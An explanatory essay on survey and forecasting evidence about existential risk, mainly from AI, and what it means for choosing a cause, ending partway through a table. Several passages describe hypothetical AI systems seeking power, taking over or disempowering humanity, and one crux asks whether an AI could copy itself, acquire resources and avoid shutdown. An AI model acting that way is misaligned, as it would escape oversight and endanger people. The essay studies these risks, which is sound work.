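# Do people who work on existential risk expect catastrophe within decades, and what does that imply for choosing a cause?

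## What the belief is and why it bears on the choice of cause

Existential risk is the chance of an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. A small research field has developed since the early 2000s to study such risks, covering nuclear war, engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence (AI) and natural hazards such as asteroids. Many people in the field think such an event has a substantial chance of happening within the lifetime of people now alive, mostly because of AI. Whether they are right is a separate question from how someone who agrees with them should donate or choose a career.

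The argument for working on these risks usually began with future generations. In April 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* that it didn't need to. He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who then gave AI capable of transforming society a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. For anyone under about 50, he wrote, "unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know". (Unaligned AI pursues goals its makers didn't intend.) People can understand that concern without having any view about duties to people in the year 30,000. Alexander thought the same was true of work on pandemics and nuclear weapons, since the typical funded project aims to prevent a disaster in the next 10 to 30 years. He acknowledged that people concerned about the far future would sometimes choose different projects, such as slightly raising economic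 growth so that the gains compound over centuries, but he rarely saw anyone working on them.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), which calls a risk existential if it could wipe out intelligent life from Earth before its time, or permanently ruin most of that life's chances of a good future. The plainest case is human extinction. The definition also covers cases where humanity survives but never recovers from a collapse, reaches advanced technology in a bad form that cannot be corrected, or does well for a time and then ruins its prospects for good.

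The case that matters most in debates about AI is permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but lose control of their future for good. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that this could happen to a large, healthy and prosperous population if people gradually handed decisions over to AI and nobody could later reverse the handover. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large part of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers. A disaster that kills billions but leaves survivors able to rebuild is therefore a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

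Loose wording can hide these differences. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) quotes a definition from the International AI Safety Report under which AI systems escape anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Read literally, that definition covers both a long crisis that people eventually end and human extinction.

### The older case, from the number of future people

Bostrom's original argument for giving existential risks priority did not claim that catastrophe was near. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimated that 10^23 people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, assuming about 10^13 stars with 10^10 people around each. On these figures, every second of delay in settling it forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk still matters more than speed, because galaxies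 last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. By his estimate, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The later paper reaches a similar result without assuming that people settle space. If a billion people can live on Earth sustainably for another billion years, and each lives about a century, then 10^16 lives lie ahead. Lowering the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point saves a hundred million lives in expectation. Bostrom used calculations like this to derive a rule of thumb for impartial altruists, called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

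People will find these numbers persuasive only if they accept a good deal of moral philosophy. The outlook behind them is now called longtermism. In a reply to Alexander that partly defended this outlook, the philosopher William MacAskill defined longtermism as the view that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority, and strong longtermism as the view that it should be the key priority. People with a person-affecting view, as the term is used here, reject the basis of this calculation. They count only the interests of people who already exist, so they see no loss in preventing future people from existing.

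Bostrom also considered the person-affecting utilitarian. If no one now alive will live to enjoy the settled universe, he wrote, each of the six billion people then living would lose about 40 years of life in a sudden extinction, a loss in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would then be "very important but not completely dominating". But if advanced technology might greatly extend the lives of people already here, a person-affecting utilitarian has a reason to want it quickly, and must weigh the danger of an accident that ends the species against the certainty that people are dying of old age in the meantime.

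If catastrophe is near and fairly likely, even people who doubt total utilitarianism can be persuaded to work on preventing it. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda made much the same case as Alexander two months earlier, in *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* (2022). It was advice to fellow members of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. Nanda argued that most of the movement's conclusions follow from two claims, that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime and that biological risks have at least a 0.1% chance. His own figure for AI was 10 to 20%, with high uncertainty. He described himself as highly sceptical of total utilitarianism and vaguely sympathetic to person-affecting views, yet he worked on AI safety full time. Even counting only the eight billion people alive now, a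 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.1% chance to 8 million.

The journalist Matthew Yglesias made this point with an analogy in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, a 2022 piece in his newsletter, Slow Boring. He imagines someone running a bed-net programme who discovers a new malaria parasite that is very likely to wipe out humanity within the lifespan of people alive today. That person would have to convince others that the parasite was real, but wouldn't have to convert them to the moral outlook that had led to the bed nets. Yglesias sees the claim about AI the same way. Whether it is true is contentious, but the ethics are uncontroversial once someone accepts that it is.

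However, Nanda's argument fails if the probability is only one in a million, while Bostrom's still works. A one-in-a-million chance comes to 8,000 expected deaths, which is serious but no larger than the toll of many ordinary health problems. Nanda concedes that the philosophical claims he would rather skip may become much more important for readers who reject his percentages.

### Four claims inside one belief

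A person who says that AI threatens human survival may be asserting any or all of the following:

- a dangerous technology will arrive within decades;
- it will cause a catastrophe;
- the catastrophe will kill everyone, as opposed to many people or none;
- extra money or work can lower the chance.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn at each stage of their analysis that evidence for one of these does little to support the others. People can also reach the same overall estimate for different reasons. To take invented numbers, someone might give artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, an 80% chance of arriving by 2060, a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives, and a 50% chance of killing everyone if there is a catastrophe. Multiplied together, these give an 8% chance of extinction. A second person could also reach 8% by expecting AGI much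 later but being much more pessimistic about what follows, and the two would have reason to fund different things.

The product also leaves something out. Sienicki and Sienicki split existential risk into two parts:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Q is the chance that humanity, after suffering the catastrophe, avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The last term covers gradual loss of control without a disaster along the way, and leaving it out means assuming that this has zero probability.

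A person's timeline is their forecast of when AGI or another dangerous technology will arrive, and it matters most to people choosing a career. A student who expects AGI in 2030 has little use for a research degree that ends in 2032. In *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, an article for the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) calls AGI within a decade "surprisingly plausible (though far from guaranteed)". Nuclear weapons need no such forecast because they arrived in 1945. But expecting AGI soon is not in itself a reason for fear or hope, because the same systems that might be dangerous might also bring medical breakthroughs and cheap clean energy.

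Nanda follows the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith in arguing that catastrophe could come from AI systems that are superhuman at important tasks, can make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would get them. Such a system might have reason to compete with humanity for control, though he thinks it "by no means obvious" that the argument holds. A donor who expects AGI but trusts its makers to control it has little reason to pay for research on control, but could still worry about misuse. Qureshi's examples of misuse are engineered pathogens, cyberattacks and small groups using AI to seize power.

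The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war ends human history. 80,000 Hours points out in *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* that the larger war is only about 1% worse on a person-affecting view that counts only present people. Whether the last survivors die is therefore close to decisive for a longtermist donor but nearly irrelevant to a donor with that view. Nanda says he does not much care about the difference. Permanent disempowerment, by contrast, may destroy most of what a longtermist values while killing few or none of the people now alive, so a figure for "extinction or disempowerment" overstates the chance of dying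 by an unknown amount.

Choosing a cause means deciding which problem to give money or working time to, when the aim is to do the most good. 80,000 Hours compares problems by how large, how neglected and how tractable they are. Tractability is how much of a problem a given amount of extra money or work would solve. A donor who is certain that catastrophe is coming may still find nothing useful to fund. Yglesias took AI risk seriously in 2022 but found that he could do almost nothing more about it, since writing the same column every week would help nobody. He had never seen anyone claim to need only another $75 million for a plan with a high probability of averting extinction. Qureshi is more hopeful because she estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI, so a newcomer may find useful work that nobody is doing. Alexander's post measures tractability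 in money, with a rough estimate of what it would cost to lower the risk.

### "Before 2100", "within ten years" and "ever"

A probability of extinction means little without a time period. The probability that humanity will ever go extinct is the least informative, because the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, so people could rate it high whatever they believe about AI.

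"Before 2100" is more specific, but it leaves the timing open. Suppose two people each give extinction a 10% chance between 2026 and 2100. If the first thinks the danger is the same every year, their estimate for the first ten years is about 1.4%. If the second thinks nearly all the danger comes in the years when AGI first appears, and expects AGI soon, their ten-year estimate could be close to the full 10%. Only the second person has grounds to rush, though both would give the same answer to a question about 2100.

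The difference also affects who would die. A person aged 40 in 2026 would be 114 in 2100, and a catastrophe in 2095 would mostly kill people not yet born. Alexander's phrase "you and everyone you know" therefore applies only to a catastrophe within the next few decades, and a donor who counts only people alive today should give much less weight to catastrophes later in the century.

For a longtermist, the value of reducing existential risk now depends on whether the danger eventually ends. Alexander mentions several popular phrases, including "the precipice", that share the idea that risk is concentrated in the near future. The time of perils hypothesis adds that risk will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the present period. If risk never falls, surviving this century secures much less of the long future in Bostrom's calculations.

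The nearness of a catastrophe has mixed effects on tractability. If it is near, there is less time for research, training and legislation. If it is distant, Nanda notes, the dangerous systems may rest on methods nobody has invented yet, and making them safe in advance would be much harder.

### Nuclear war, pandemics and AI

Natural hazards contribute little to the belief. Humans have survived asteroids, volcanic eruptions and other natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so Bostrom thinks it unlikely that any of them will cause human extinction in the next hundred years. Humans have no comparable record of surviving new technologies.

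Nuclear war is the oldest of the man-made threats. Smoke from burning cities could dim sunlight and ruin harvests for years, though modelling teams disagree about how much smoke would rise and how many people would starve. Even in the grim scenarios, some people survive. Engineered pandemics could go further. 80,000 Hours thinks one could kill more than 90% of the population, and as biotechnology gets cheaper, more people gain the means to create one each year. Killing everyone would still be very hard. As Nanda says, it would require killing even Australian farmers and submarine crews, and he finds it easier to see how AI could do that than how a disease could.

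Most of his colleagues seem to agree. In the same reply to Alexander, MacAskill wrote that the median view among people working on existential risk, himself included, is that AI accounts for the large majority of it. Part of the reason is that a capable AI system with goals that conflict with human survival might change its plan if a few thousand people took shelter from its first attack, which a virus can't do. AI can also cause an existential catastrophe by disempowering humanity without mass death, which is not a natural result of a pandemic or a nuclear war. And it can increase the other dangers, by helping someone design a pathogen or by giving one nuclear power cause to fear that a rival is about to gain a permanent lead.

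How soon people expect catastrophe has also affected which cause they choose. The future founders of 80,000 Hours focused on global poverty in 2009, then on factory farming and later on future generations. By 2014 the organisation was writing about pandemics, and since 2016 it has ranked AI and catastrophic pandemics as top issues. *80,000 Hours’ List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) ranks power-seeking AI first, extreme concentration of power second and engineered pandemics third. It gives the possible arrival of AGI as soon as 2030 as the reason AI has become more urgent.

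The case for putting AI first is also the most conditional of the three. Nuclear arsenals and laboratories that could make a dangerous pathogen already exist. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that many of the scenarios in which AI ends humanity depend on capabilities that no system has yet demonstrated or on social conditions that may never arise.

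## Surveys of people who work on existential risk

Researchers have asked people in the field several times since 2008 how likely they think a catastrophe is. In the surveys since 2020, the median answers range from 5% to 30%, depending on the outcome and time period in the question. All of these surveys were small, and many respondents had presumably chosen their work because they already thought the risk was serious.

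### Surveys before 2026

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked attendees at a conference on global catastrophic risks how likely superintelligent AI was to drive humans extinct by 2100. The attendees gave much lower estimates than AI safety researchers did in 2021, when asked about any permanent loss of humanity's potential. The difference in wording may explain part of the gap, since extinction by a set date is a much narrower outcome.

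In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 of them replied (56%). They recruited some independent researchers and others from a dozen organisations, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the funder Open Philanthropy, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose staff have long been among the most pessimistic in the field.

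Respondents estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI, which the survey defined in Bostrom's terms. The definition included catastrophes that AI causes directly, disasters that would not have happened without it, and futures where humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. With no time limit, the median answer was 10% and the mean 23%. For the next 50 years, the median was 5% and the mean 12%. The means are higher because a minority gave very high answers. Of the questions in these surveys, the 50-year one comes closest to testing the belief that catastrophe is likely within decades, and at least half of those who answered it said 5% or less.

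Another question asked for the probability if people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or the related "rationality" movement did no further work on AI safety and governance. The median was 25% and the mean 32%. On average, respondents thought that their own circle's future work would lower the risk by about nine percentage points, from 32% to 23%. Anyone who believes that has a strong reason to join in. But respondents were estimating the value of their own movement's work, and the nine points cover all of its future work, not what one more researcher or another million dollars would achieve.

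The same researchers disagreed about how a catastrophe would happen. Clarke and his colleagues asked them to suppose that one had occurred and to say how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause:

- a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world;
- many AI systems accidentally learn to seek influence, and people lose all control of the future;
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, in place of what people care about;
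- AI makes a war between humans worse;
- someone misuses AI deliberately.

The median for each specific scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Individual answers varied much more. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two of them. Respondents rated their confidence from 0, for answers picked at random, to 6, for the kind of certainty people have about a fair die, and the median rating was 2. So the 10% does not reflect a shared theory of what will go wrong.

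Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, ran a shorter survey in May 2021. He sent it to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organisations, and 44 replied (38%). He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" for each of two reasons. The median answer was 20% (mean about 30%) for humanity not having done enough technical safety research, and 30% (mean about 40%) for AI systems not having done what the people deploying them wanted.

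Neither of Bensinger's questions included a date or referred to death, so a person could answer 30% to the second and still expect to die of old age. One respondent pointed out that the wording could describe either the destruction of the world or a future far better than the present that could have been better still, and tried to give an answer between the two. Bensinger would count the loss of a tenth of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, whereas the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term only when most of that potential is lost.

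Clarke's survey produced lower numbers than Bensinger's, though Clarke thought it should have produced higher ones because his question covered misuse and war as well as AI systems that fail to do what people want. The difference is probably partly due to who replied. Of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked, five were at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in Clarke's survey. The MIRI staff gave a mean of 80% on Bensinger's second question, while respondents from the other named organisations gave 28%. Removing the five MIRI answers would lower the overall mean from about 40% to about 35%.

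The answer format may also have affected the results. Clarke's respondents chose from a list that began at one in a million and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%, which Bensinger thought could make low answers look normal. Bensinger's respondents typed in a number. But he acknowledged that those who knew he rated the risk highly may have leaned towards his view.

In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a permanent and drastic loss of value from unsolved technical safety problems above 10%. On a similar question in 2021, only 11 of the 19 respondents (58%) from those organisations who did technical or strategy research gave a probability above 10%.

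### The 2026 Summit survey

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field. In February 2026, before that year's meeting, the organisers asked attendees: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" They published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them. The median was 25% and the mean 34%.

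| Survey | Replies | Outcome | Period | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | 75 of 135 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | Any time | 10% | 23% |
| Same survey | | Same outcome | 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 of about 117 | Future drastically worse for lack of safety research | Any time | 20% | 30% |
| Same survey | | Future drastically worse because AI systems did not do what their deployers wanted | Any time | 30% | 40% |
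| Summit, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

These figures can't show whether the field has become more worried since 2020, because both the questions and the respondents changed. For example, the Summit question covers every cause of catastrophe, while the earlier ones were about AI.

The Summit answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Answers in the twenties were the most common, but nine people said 70% or more. Even the lowest answer was five times the 1% risk that Nanda thought was enough to settle the choice of cause, although his figure was for extinction from AI alone.

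The question combined two very different outcomes, extinction and disempowerment, so nobody can work out how much of the 25% is extinction. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". Another thought full extinction fairly hard to bring about. Several respondents had their own definitions of disempowerment, so two people could expect the same future and give different answers. One would not count a future in which considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were no longer around. Another excluded a deliberate handover to a successor species, possibly of AIs, that kept many human values.

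The organisers also asked for the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. They defined AGI as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not employers had adopted it. The median answer was 2033, and the middle half of answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Among the 48 people who also gave a year for a 25% chance, the typical answer was 2030. Because the definition includes physical work, some respondents gave later dates than they would have for office work. One said their date would have been one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs.

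Hardly anyone at the Summit, then, thought AGI was far off, whereas machine-learning researchers in a large 2023 survey gave dates for full automation that ranged over most of a century. Although the Summit answers were close together, each respondent may have been very uncertain, because each answer is the middle of one person's range, and those ranges can be huge. In January 2026, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for predicting very rapid progress, gave a 10% chance that superintelligent AI would arrive by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2195.

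If most of the danger comes from AGI, and AGI is likely by the mid-2030s, much of the 25% risk presumably falls within the next few decades. But the organisers asked only about the whole period up to 2100, and some respondents may expect a slow loss of control that becomes permanent much later in the century.

People who expected AGI sooner tended slightly toward higher risk estimates. The correlation between predicted AGI year and risk was −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates. With 59 respondents, a correlation that weak is borderline statistically significant. Many people in the field evidently expect AGI soon and think humanity will probably survive it.

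### What Summit respondents would fund

Timelines were more clearly connected with how people wanted to spend money. Respondents rated several risks and fields on a scale from −2 (much less money and effort) to +2 (much more). Work to stop people from using AI to take over, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, had the highest average, +0.78. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more money and effort to go to this work. Work on "better futures", which aims to make the long-run future good as well as to make sure there is one, averaged +0.51.

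Takeover by misaligned AI systems themselves received an average score of −0.14. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on it, and people who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less. The negative average seems odd in a group so worried about AI, and the organisers called it perhaps their most surprising result. One critic thought the question itself easily explained it. Some respondents may have imagined a fixed budget, in which more for one risk means less for another, while others imagined the whole budget growing. A negative score may also mean only that a person thinks the problem already gets enough.

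When asked to choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, respondents most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 options. In memos written for the event, attendees broadly agreed that the field lacked talented people more than money. That would favour a career in the field over a donation to it, at least for people with the right skills. One respondent said the field needed experienced people who could start and lead organisations, and complained that most existing AI safety fellowships serve as internship programmes for the AI companies.

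### From takeover to deaths

None of these surveys asked how many people would die. In a discussion of the Summit results, however, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a figure that makes a rough calculation possible. He put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He also said he mostly agreed with an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, his colleague at the research organisation Redwood Research, of what would follow. Greenblatt's guess is that a takeover would kill around half of the people now alive, in expectation, and that it would have about a 25% chance of leading to literal extinction. Multiplying gives:

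P(a given living person dies because of a takeover within ten years) = 0.35 × 0.50 ≈ 17%

P(extinction following a takeover within ten years) = 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 9%

With eight billion people alive, the first figure amounts to about 1.4 billion expected deaths. It is half of the original 35%, so someone who took "35% chance of takeover" to mean "35% chance that I will be killed" would overestimate their risk by a factor of two. The figure covers takeovers within ten years, but the deaths could come later, so it is not the chance of dying within ten years.

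"In expectation" means that Greenblatt's estimate of half the population is an average over very different outcomes. For example, the overall figure would be half if a quarter of takeovers killed everyone now alive and the rest killed a third of people on average.

Greenblatt's 9% is harder to interpret because it covers extinction at any point in the 300 years after a takeover, and an extinction in 2250 would kill nobody alive in 2026. He also excludes cases where people make an informed choice to stop existing or to change themselves into something very inhuman, and he doesn't count people as dead if they agreed to have their minds uploaded to a computer. The 17% is therefore more relevant to someone who cares only about people now living, while a longtermist may care most about the original 35%.

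Applying Greenblatt's proportions to the Summit median of 25% would give roughly a 12% chance of death and a 6% chance of extinction. This assumes that every catastrophe included in the 25% is an AI takeover of the kind he has in mind and happens within the lifetimes of people now alive. A gradual disempowerment completed in the 2090s would meet neither condition, so 12% is probably too high for the average person alive today. The proportions are also one researcher's guess, though another mostly agrees with them.

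### Who was in the room

People who think existential risk is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it. The Summit organisers acknowledged that their sample probably leaned towards people who had already concluded that the risks deserved dedicated work. One reader of the results pointed out that the timeline estimates have a similar problem. Someone who expects AGI in a century has less reason to go into AI safety, and people who worry mainly about AI's current harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. The surveys are good evidence of what people in the field believe, but much weaker evidence that those beliefs are true, because holding them is one of the main reasons for being in the field.

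The effect of selection within the field on the numbers is less obvious. One critic of the Summit survey argued that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their agreement with a cluster of ideas. He associated these ideas with effective altruism, the Constellation research centre in Berkeley and Trajan House, an Oxford building that has housed several of the movement's organisations. He estimated that the cluster represents roughly 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He disliked what he saw as an echo chamber, in which organisers invite people who share a set of ideas, give them memos by central figures in the group, poll them, and report that the field's leaders agree.

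Ollie Rodriguez, who ran the survey, accepted that the event selected for such views but thought this fair for a meeting about existential risk. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, replied that this missed the point, because other groups care about existential risk too. He listed MIRI, the campaigners at Pause AI, academic machine learning, researchers who study how many AI systems and institutions interact, and Anthropic. One attendee thought that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. Ngo was more concerned about whether the Summit had invited each group's leading critics of the consensus, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI or the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks. He guessed that it would do moderately well on that test. He also doubted that so large a gathering could include only leaders, so the averages would mix the views of a few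 influential thinkers with those of many others.

Some of the missing people would have raised the average. In *aog's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer describes MIRI, Pause AI and several allied groups as "united by high p(doom)", slang for the probability of catastrophe from AI. Bensinger's survey supports this for MIRI, whose staff gave a mean of 80%. Others, perhaps including many academics, would have lowered the average. Adding ten people at 80% would raise the Summit mean from 34% to about 41%, and adding ten at 1% would lower it to about 29%. A different guest list from the same field would probably have changed the mean by several points without making the risk look small.

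Shared reading is a bigger problem for the spending results. Several widely read memos promoted work on AI-enabled human takeover, the risk for which respondents most wanted extra resources. Rodriguez agreed that the agenda and some of the most popular memos had emphasised this risk, and that some people had answered after reading them. But he thought many had probably answered before reading them, though he didn't have full data. The organisers highlighted some memos at the start but soon switched to ranking them by attendees' votes, which suggests that the emphasis came partly from the attendees. Rodriguez concluded that the effect was real but smaller than the critic believed.

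Reading the same things for years could also make people's probabilities converge, and a few weeks of memos would add little to that. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, and perhaps gave up some of academia's strengths. Agreement among 59 people is weaker evidence if they formed their views from the same essays and conversations than if they reached similar figures separately. None of the surveys measured how much respondents had deferred to one another. One reader of Bensinger's results suggested asking people for two figures, one from their own reasoning and one that took account of others' views, and predicted that the second set would be closer together.

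Non-response adds further uncertainty, but for Clarke's survey we can calculate a lower bound. If all 75 respondents answered the main question, and none of the 60 people who ignored the survey would have said 10% or more, at least 38 of the 135 people contacted (28%) would still have said so. The same calculation is impossible for the Summit, because the published results don't include the number of attendees or how many kept their answers private.

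Some people may also have held back their real views. One participant in the 2020 survey later recalled worrying that he or the community would look strange if he gave 65% for outcomes to which he expected respected colleagues to give 10%, though he gave his real figures anyway. Bensinger suspected that this pressure affects public estimates more, because someone who calls a risk likely can come across as a crank, while someone who calls it small but worrying comes across as a careful scientist. However, public estimates were not consistently lower than anonymous ones. Bensinger's anonymous survey produced higher figures than most earlier public estimates, but the three earlier anonymous surveys produced lower figures than his.

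Other recent work has had similar trouble finding a balanced sample. The interviewer behind *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) looked for a range of opinions but spoke to nobody from MIRI, because none of the staff he approached were available. Many of his interviewees criticised MIRI, and all of them were already at least somewhat persuaded that AI is an existential risk. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) opened a poll on disputed questions in AI alignment to a wider readership in July 2026. The poll had already gone to a panel of 14 researchers, and the organisers planned to compare the two sets of answers. The comparison might help show where the panel differs from the wider community, though 14 people are too few to represent a field.

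All the surveys since 2020 recruited participants from AI safety or general existential-risk circles. They show little about the expectations of specialists in biosecurity or nuclear weapons, many of whom have spent their careers on dangers that already exist.

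## Forecasting tournaments and surveys of other experts

People outside the field mostly give lower estimates than people inside it, but the size of the gap varies by group. Generalist forecasters with strong records put the chance that AI kills everyone by 2100 well below 1%. AI researchers, most of whom don't work on existential risk, have typically answered 5% or 10% when asked for the chance of either extinction or permanent disempowerment.

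### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 89 superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, and 80 experts on AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

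Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, before the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read another team's reasoning and could revise its forecasts. The Institute rewarded accuracy only on questions that would resolve within a few years, because questions about 2100 would resolve too late for prizes. On the long-run questions it rewarded people for predicting what other participants would forecast, and it gave prizes for explanations that others found persuasive.

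These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

For each particular cause, the experts in the table are specialists in it. Experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about extinction than about mass death. Experts rated a nuclear catastrophe twice as likely as superforecasters did, and extinction from engineered pathogens a hundred times as likely.

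The superforecasters also thought that nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was more likely to kill everyone. A donor who trusts them and cares mainly about people alive today could therefore reasonably rank nuclear war above AI, while a longtermist who trusts them would rank AI higher.

Both the AI experts and the superforecasters placed most of the century's risk of extinction from AI after 2050. The AI experts' median forecasts were 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. The superforecasters' medians for the same dates were 0.0001%, 0.03% and 0.38%.

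About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may therefore come from the same selection effect found in surveys of the field itself.

### How little the arguments changed

Months of discussion barely moved either side. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which knowledge of AI can't easily explain. The disagreement seems to come more from a general difference in how readily people believe that something unprecedented and terrible will happen.

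In 2023 the Institute ran a smaller and more intensive exercise, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and discussion. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

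The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI would exist. Both put the chance at close to 90% that, by 2100, AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work. They did not expect the next few years to settle their disagreement about the risk. The organisers looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. The best one was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap between the groups.

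The two groups' forecasts for the next 1,000 years were much closer. The sceptics' median probability of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or a severe fall in human wellbeing, was 30%, and the worried group's was 40%. Many sceptics evidently accepted that AI could end badly but expected it to take centuries, with time for people to adapt. That should reassure someone who cares only about people alive today, but a longtermist might not find it very reassuring.

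### Scores on the questions that have resolved

By the middle of 2025, enough of the tournament's short-run questions had resolved for the Institute to score the forecasts. Overall, the superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate, but both groups had underestimated progress in AI, especially the superforecasters. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In 2022, the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%.

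The Institute found no relationship between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk, so we can't conclude that the experts were right about extinction. The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't help to choose between high and low estimates either. Someone who gave a 0.0001% chance of extinction by 2030 and someone who gave 0.02% both expected humanity to survive until then, so its survival will barely favour one estimate over the other.

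A superforecaster's record is also much less informative about tiny probabilities than about moderate ones. Anyone can check whether events a person gave a 75% chance happened about three-quarters of the time. Checking one-in-a-million forecasts the same way would require millions of them. The questions on which superforecasters earned their reputation were mostly about the near future, and few involved very low probabilities.

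The scores do bear on one part of the reasoning, the estimate of how soon powerful AI will arrive. The median superforecaster in 2022 gave about a 20% chance that Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2050. If a low estimate of extinction by 2050 rested mainly on doubt that AGI would arrive by then, the mistakes about AI progress are a reason to raise it. Those mistakes matter less for the estimates of the sceptics in the 2023 exercise, who expected powerful AI this century and still thought catastrophe very unlikely.

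### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new forecasts every few weeks or months through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). By spring 2026, the superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts. In the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the public. The Institute defined AGI demandingly, as AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median forecast was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. The median at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security was 2033.

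In May and June 2026 the panel considered catastrophe, with the same threshold as the 2022 tournament. The organisers described two futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave these probabilities of a catastrophe caused by AI:

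| Progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
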